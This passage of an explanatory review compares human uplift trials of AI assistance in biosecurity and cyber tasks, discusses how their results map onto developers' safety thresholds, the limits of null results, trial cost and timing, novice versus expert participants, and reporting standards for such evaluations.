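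Li and colleagues describe that difference as a gain over unassisted play, but players chose how to talk to the coach. More thoughtful players may explain themselves more and also play better, with or without AI. The control group had no coach, so the researchers could not pick out similar players in it for comparison. They adjusted for several measures of skill taken before the coach appeared, which makes prior ability a less likely explanation but doesn't rule out a general habit of thinking carefully. A trial that randomly assigned people to explain their thinking would test this better.

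Two other studies found some lasting benefit. In one, participants in Argentina completed a business task and then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among less educated participants, those who had used the assistant scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on these questions than those who had not, compared with 1.24 on the task itself. The education gap among people who had used AI was 0.20. Heavy users of the assistant did much better on the questions only if they had also put sustained effort into the task, though this too is a correlation.

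Brynjolfsson and colleagues used unplanned software outages to see how customer-support agents worked without AI. During outages, agents who had been using the AI finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The benefit grew with months of use and appeared only among agents who had followed the AI's suggestions closely from the start. These estimates are imprecise because outages were rare, and the agents who followed the suggestions may already have been quicker learners. The researchers could measure only chat length during outages, so they do not know whether agents resolved as many problems.

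The studies that found lasting benefits tested people on the same problem or job, while the consultants and Othello players faced new questions and positions. The support agents had also used AI for months rather than hours. A future trial could separate these explanations by randomly varying how long people use AI, then testing everyone without it on both familiar and new tasks.

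## How do the biosecurity and cyber studies compare, and what decisions can they support?

The biosecurity and cyber studies reached different results, but they also differed in who took part, how long people worked, which models they used and how researchers judged success. The table compares seven of them and describes safeguards where their status is known. A study marked "Not confirmed" in the last column may still have had a plan.

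| Study | Participants | Time | Control | Models and safeguards | Outcome | Main estimate | Pre-registered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | 8 weeks | Internet | Leading mid-2025 models, safety classifiers off | Three hands-on laboratory tasks | 5.2% completed all three with AI, 6.6% without | Yes |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | About 3 days per attempt | Internet | ChatGPT o1 | One hands-on laboratory task | 4 of 5 succeeded with AI, 3 of 5 without | Not confirmed |
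| *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | 57 novices | Up to 13 hours on the longest task | Internet | Leading mid-2025 models; about 10% of users mentioned trouble with safeguards | Marked answers and coding tasks | About 17% accuracy with AI, 5% without | Not confirmed |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 people with little or no relevant training | 1 or 2 days | Internet | Unreleased Amazon model, before added mitigations | Experts' grades of written plans | Material uplift in one domain of four | Criteria set in advance |
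| Anthropic, Mythos Preview protocol trial | 18 PhD biologists | 16 hours | Internet | Claude Mythos Preview | Critical failures in a written protocol | Average of 4.3 with AI, fewer than without | Not confirmed |
| Wan and colleagues | 31 novices and 31 experts | 1 hour per condition | Search engine | Llama 3, unmoderated | Stages of a hacking challenge | Novices completed 39 stages with AI, 32 without; experts 6% fewer with AI | Not confirmed |
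| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 novices and technical people | 8 hours | No AI | Leading 2025 models, safeguards on | Attacks on practice systems | On the easiest chain, gains of 18 points for novices and 5 for technical people | Not confirmed |

### Does hands-on work explain the difference?

AI assistance helped novices a great deal on written biology questions but had little or no measurable effect on their laboratory work. The obvious explanation is that AI supplies knowledge but not manual skill.

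The fairest comparison is between the trial by Hong and colleagues and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, because both gave novices leading models from mid-2025 and gave control groups internet access. For a typical laboratory task, the pooled analysis estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The equivalent figure for written tasks was about 3.5 (2.4 to 5.4). If both intervals are sound, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But ten people gave most of the written answers, so the interval for the written tasks is probably too narrow.

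Even if the gap is real, manual skill may not be the cause. Novices in the laboratory had eight weeks to learn from the internet, while those answering written questions had at most 90 minutes per question. The extra time may have let the laboratory control group catch up. The written questions also came from benchmarks on which models were already known to do well.

The cyber trial is further evidence against a simple divide between hands-on and written tasks. Attacking a practice system requires no manual skill beyond typing, yet almost everyone failed the harder attack chains with or without AI. Long tasks may be difficult because people have to get many steps right in a row, whether in a lab or at a computer.

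Results also varied within studies. In the laboratory, the AI arm was ahead in cell culture but not in cloning, where the models' advice was often bad. Among the written tasks, AI gave no advantage on the virology task that came with a helpful published paper. The benefit of AI may have depended more on how much information the model could add to what participants could easily find elsewhere than on whether the task was done in a laboratory or in writing.

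Differences in safeguards and task format do not explain the pattern on their own either. Hong and colleagues switched safety classifiers off, and half the AI users in the cyber trial met refusals, but neither trial found clear uplift on its main outcome. Paper tasks do not always produce a large gain, since RAND and OpenAI found no significant gain on them with models from 2023.

The studies differ in at least six ways (participants, time, control, model, safeguards and outcome), and these differences occur together, so the data cannot separate their effects. A regression with a constant and one term for each difference would have seven terms, enough to fit any seven results perfectly. Readers can therefore use the table to come up with explanations, but not to test them.

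A new trial could isolate the effect of hands-on work. Researchers would randomly assign novices to use AI or the internet, grade each novice's written plan for a harmless laboratory task, and then have everyone attempt the task. The people, models and control would be the same for both outcomes.

### From a measured ratio to a safety threshold

AI developers publish safety frameworks, which state in advance which capabilities would require stronger protections. Gupta and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. All five link release decisions to risk thresholds, but they differ substantially in how they define and test those thresholds.

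According to Gupta and colleagues, the frameworks largely share three requirements for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks: the user is not an expert, the model's help enables that person to produce and deploy a weapon reliably, and the model gives expert-level instruction that provides material uplift. This summary may fit Amazon's framework better than the others, since most of the researchers worked at Amazon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* noted in 2025 that Anthropic and OpenAI both counted uplift to a malicious novice as one of several ways a model could reach a high-risk level.

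Thresholds that use words such as "material", "meaningful" and "reliably" do not specify how large an effect must be. A study measures the effect on a substitute task in a particular group of volunteers, so someone has to decide what size of effect on that task would indicate that the model had crossed the threshold.

Amazon's study shows one way to do this. Besides the test for material uplift described earlier, Gupta and colleagues set three supporting criteria. Experts had to rate at least 10% of the plans written with the model as containing expert-level instruction. At least 70% of those plans had to involve interactive technical instruction from the model. The experts' average estimates of success also had to exceed a figure based on past real-world attempts. The researchers would conclude that the model provided uplift only if it met every criterion.

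All four domains easily passed the first two supporting criteria, so these didn't help distinguish between them. Between 19% and 69% of plans met the standard for expert-level instruction, and at least 96% involved interactive instruction. The decision therefore depended on material uplift and the estimates of success, and only the radiological domain passed both. Amazon responded by adding safeguards and retesting. This was a reasonable use of the evidence, since a company doesn't need proof that a plan would work before strengthening its safeguards.

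The choice of scale can also decide whether a result crosses a threshold. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates good practice with an invented model report, in which the developer agrees beforehand to raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions hold. One of these conditions is novice uplift of 30 percentage points or more.

That condition would miss some results that forecasters consider serious. Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to imagine a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 5% of novices completed the core tasks without AI and 25% with it. The gain is only 20 points, but the success rate is five times as high. The forecasters' median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7% under that assumption. ("Major" meant at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and the definition included laboratory accidents.)

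These estimates are opinions, and the forecasters may have taken such a result as a sign that AI had become more capable in general. The estimates still show that a fivefold uplift on a laboratory task need not mean a fivefold rise in risk, because an attacker also needs motive, materials and equipment, and has to avoid being caught.

A threshold based only on a ratio can be met by a small absolute increase, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% is a fivefold uplift. A usable threshold has to specify the task, the control arm, the scale and how certain the evidence must be.

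The same data can lead to different decisions depending on how much certainty is required. In the household-budget trial, the chatbot raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, with an interval from −2 to 22. Suppose a company wants to act if the true gain is 15 points or more. It will do nothing if it requires an estimate of at least 15, but it will act if its rule is to do so unless the data rule out a gain of 15. The second rule makes small, imprecise studies lead to more caution, which gives the company a reason to pay for larger ones.

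### What can a null result support?

The laboratory trial had a null result, meaning that researchers found no statistically significant effect. People have drawn very different conclusions from this result, and there are four main reasons for caution.

Researchers cannot recruit terrorists as participants, so, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, they have to guess which characteristics of such people matter most. A determined attacker might persist for months, which would probably raise the success rate both with and without AI. It is therefore hard to predict whether uplift would be larger or smaller than in the study.

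Participants may also use the models poorly. Practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* said that people often use AI less than researchers expect, but some had seen participants rely on AI and forget that they could also search the internet. Training can reduce both problems. However, many real novices would also use a model badly, so a trial with untrained users may still be realistic.

A trial usually tests only one route to harm. The laboratory trial tested whether novices working alone could learn basic techniques. It did not cover teams of experts designing something new, or AI agents that operate specialised biological software for their users. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can operate such software, but not reliably.

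Finally, models improve while a study runs. The laboratory study measured mid-2025 models, so its result is much weaker evidence about newer ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models avoid several of the earlier mistakes.

Such a result can still be useful. In a February 2026 post, METR points out that the trial established how well novices do without AI. Before the results were known, the median virology expert predicted that 30% of novices would complete all three core tasks with the internet alone, but only 6.6% did. If a later trial finds that AI adds 15 percentage points, researchers will know this is a large change from a low starting point.

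The result also changed some forecasters' estimates of the risk of a major outbreak. Of the 65 whom Parry and colleagues surveyed again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, though this may be partly because the forecasters had seen one another's predictions.

The modest revision seems about right. The null result is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots did not enable many more novices to do this work within eight weeks. It can support leaving existing protections in place instead of tightening them immediately, provided the company can still tighten them later. It is not enough to justify removing protections, because the trial could not rule out that chatbots doubled a low success rate, and it did not test other users or routes.

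### The cost and timing of trials

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and a team of four worked on it for more than a year. METR compares the cost with about $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks, and argues that a shortage of skilled people is a bigger obstacle than money.

The comparison somewhat understates the relative cost of trials, because developers can rerun a benchmark on every new model at little extra cost. METR replies that models now outscore experts on most benchmarks within months, and that those benchmarks are then much less useful for ruling out danger.

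To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, researchers would need about 320 people per arm, roughly four times as many as took part. At the same cost per participant, the trial would cost about $8 million, though the true figure should be lower because some costs are fixed.

Speed is a harder problem, because companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Analysis and publication then took months for both studies. The laboratory sessions ended in August 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026. The cyber trial ended in January 2026, and RAND published it in late May, by which time agents could already solve all its challenges.

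METR therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, instead of one for every release. Companies would still use benchmarks for each new model, and the trials would test whether benchmark results predict what people can do. Several companies could share the cost, or government institutes could run the trials. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, researchers could keep recruiting new participants as new models appeared.

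This is a sensible compromise, but models can change a lot in six months. The AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber task a model can complete alone doubles every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security. At that rate, it would grow about 2.4 times between trials. The relationship between benchmark scores and uplift found in the previous trial may also no longer hold if chatbots are replaced by agents.

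METR adds that testing several models together is efficient, since most costs are fixed once participants have been recruited. That is true for measuring whether access to current AI helps. But if each company wants a separate estimate for its own model, each model needs its own treatment arm, and the study needs more participants.

The proposal also depends on being able to reverse a release. If a later trial finds a problem, a company that runs its model on its own servers can strengthen the safeguards. Once a company has published the model's weights (the numbers needed to run it), it cannot recall the copies. Evidence therefore has to come before the release when the weights will be published, or when severe harm could occur before the next trial.

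Safeguards take months to build. METR distinguishes between deciding when to start developing them and deciding when they must work reliably. A trial may help companies decide when safeguards must work reliably, but they should decide when to start development before any trial finds dangerous uplift. Using safeguards early also gives developers time to reduce refusals of legitimate scientific questions.

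### Should studies focus on novices or experts?

Most of the participants in the table were novices or people with limited training. Amazon excluded people who had completed a relevant degree. Critics argue that testing mainly these groups detects danger too late. People with some expertise know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so AI may help them do something dangerous long before it helps an untrained person. Some past attackers had scientific training.

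On this view, a trial with novices is a lagging indicator, because its results change only after the danger has grown. A company that waited for novices to succeed could release several models already useful to a skilled attacker.

The argument is strongest for people who are held up by one or two specific problems. If a trained biologist can do nine of ten steps and AI supplies the tenth, that small amount of help lets the biologist finish, while a novice who gets the same help still has nine steps to learn. An expert can therefore finish first even if novices gain more on individual steps.

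It is unclear whether experts gain more than novices in these fields. In OpenAI's study with GPT-4, experts' accuracy rose more than students', but neither gain was statistically significant. In the cyber trial by Aguirre and colleagues, novices appeared to gain more than technical participants, but this result was also very uncertain. No laboratory trial in the table recruited experts.

One argument for continuing to study novices is that they far outnumber experts, so even a small rise in their ability could matter if each success caused great harm. Suppose a chatbot enables one more novice in every 1,000 to repair a household budget. A trial with 153 people would almost certainly fail to detect that effect, but among a million users it would mean 1,000 more repaired budgets. The argument depends on how many people in each group would try to cause harm, which uplift studies cannot measure.

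The laboratory trial can't replace research on experts, which answers different questions. METR recommends piloting expert studies now because they will be much harder to run. Experts are scarce and differ widely in experience, and success at original research is difficult to define. Testing each expert with and without AI, as radiology studies do, would control for differences in experience, but the first test could affect performance on the second.

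The most urgent gap in the evidence for release decisions is probably the lack of data on people with partial expertise. These people are easier to recruit than leading specialists and closer than novices to completing difficult work. A trial of both novices and people with laboratory experience could also show which group benefits first, if it were large enough to compare their gains.

### What should developers disclose?

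Readers can judge whether a study supports a company's decision only if the company explains how the study was done. *STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, each scored as full credit, half credit or none. Under this standard, a report is sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it gets full credit on all 28.

The criteria cover the model version, active safeguards, scoring, uncertainty and human comparison scores. Developers should also explain how the results affected their decision, what evidence would have changed it, and whether they had committed to their interpretation beforehand. They should report any notable disagreements and how long staff had to consider the results before release. These requirements make it harder for a company to reinterpret an inconvenient result.

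Gupta and colleagues write that no model report has satisfied the reporting standard's criteria. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares recent reports with the standard and argues that sharing more detail would let a wider range of experts suggest improvements. The standard assesses reporting, not the quality of the evaluation, so a good score would not show that the tests were sound.

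For uplift studies, *STREAM (ChemBio)* offers only preliminary guidance, based on interviews with people who had run them. It asks researchers to report:

- how they chose the task and the measurements;
- whom they counted as a novice and how they recruited them;
- what size of effect the study could detect;
- how they prevented and monitored contamination;
- participants' experience and training with AI, and the models, safeguards and extra tools they had.

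Many of the interviewees found planning tasks done entirely on paper "highly dubious" as a stand-in for realistic routes to harm. Companies have relied most on these tasks because they are faster and safer than laboratory work.

Official guidance has the same gap. The US standards agency NIST opened draft practices for public comment in early 2026, but they cover only automated benchmarks. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that regulators require developers to report the uplift their models may provide.

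Publishing everything another team would need to repeat a study may also help an attacker. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators consider withholding datasets with safety-critical information, adversarial findings that could help malicious users, and test questions that developers might accidentally include in a model's training data.

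*STREAM (ChemBio)* proposes giving sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that body's statement about them. This lets someone outside the company check its claims, but the public must trust that body's judgment, and other researchers still can't repeat the work. Studies that use harmless tasks and shareable materials avoid much of this problem.

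Security concerns seldom justify leaving out a study's basic statistics. Publishing the number of people in each arm, how researchers assigned them, both arms' average scores and the confidence interval does not show anyone how to cause harm. The text of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview omits the control group's average for its protocol trial, so readers cannot calculate the uplift from the text alone.

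Sharing detailed records also lets other researchers correct mistakes that a summary would hide, as Rodriguez and colleagues did for the cloning task.
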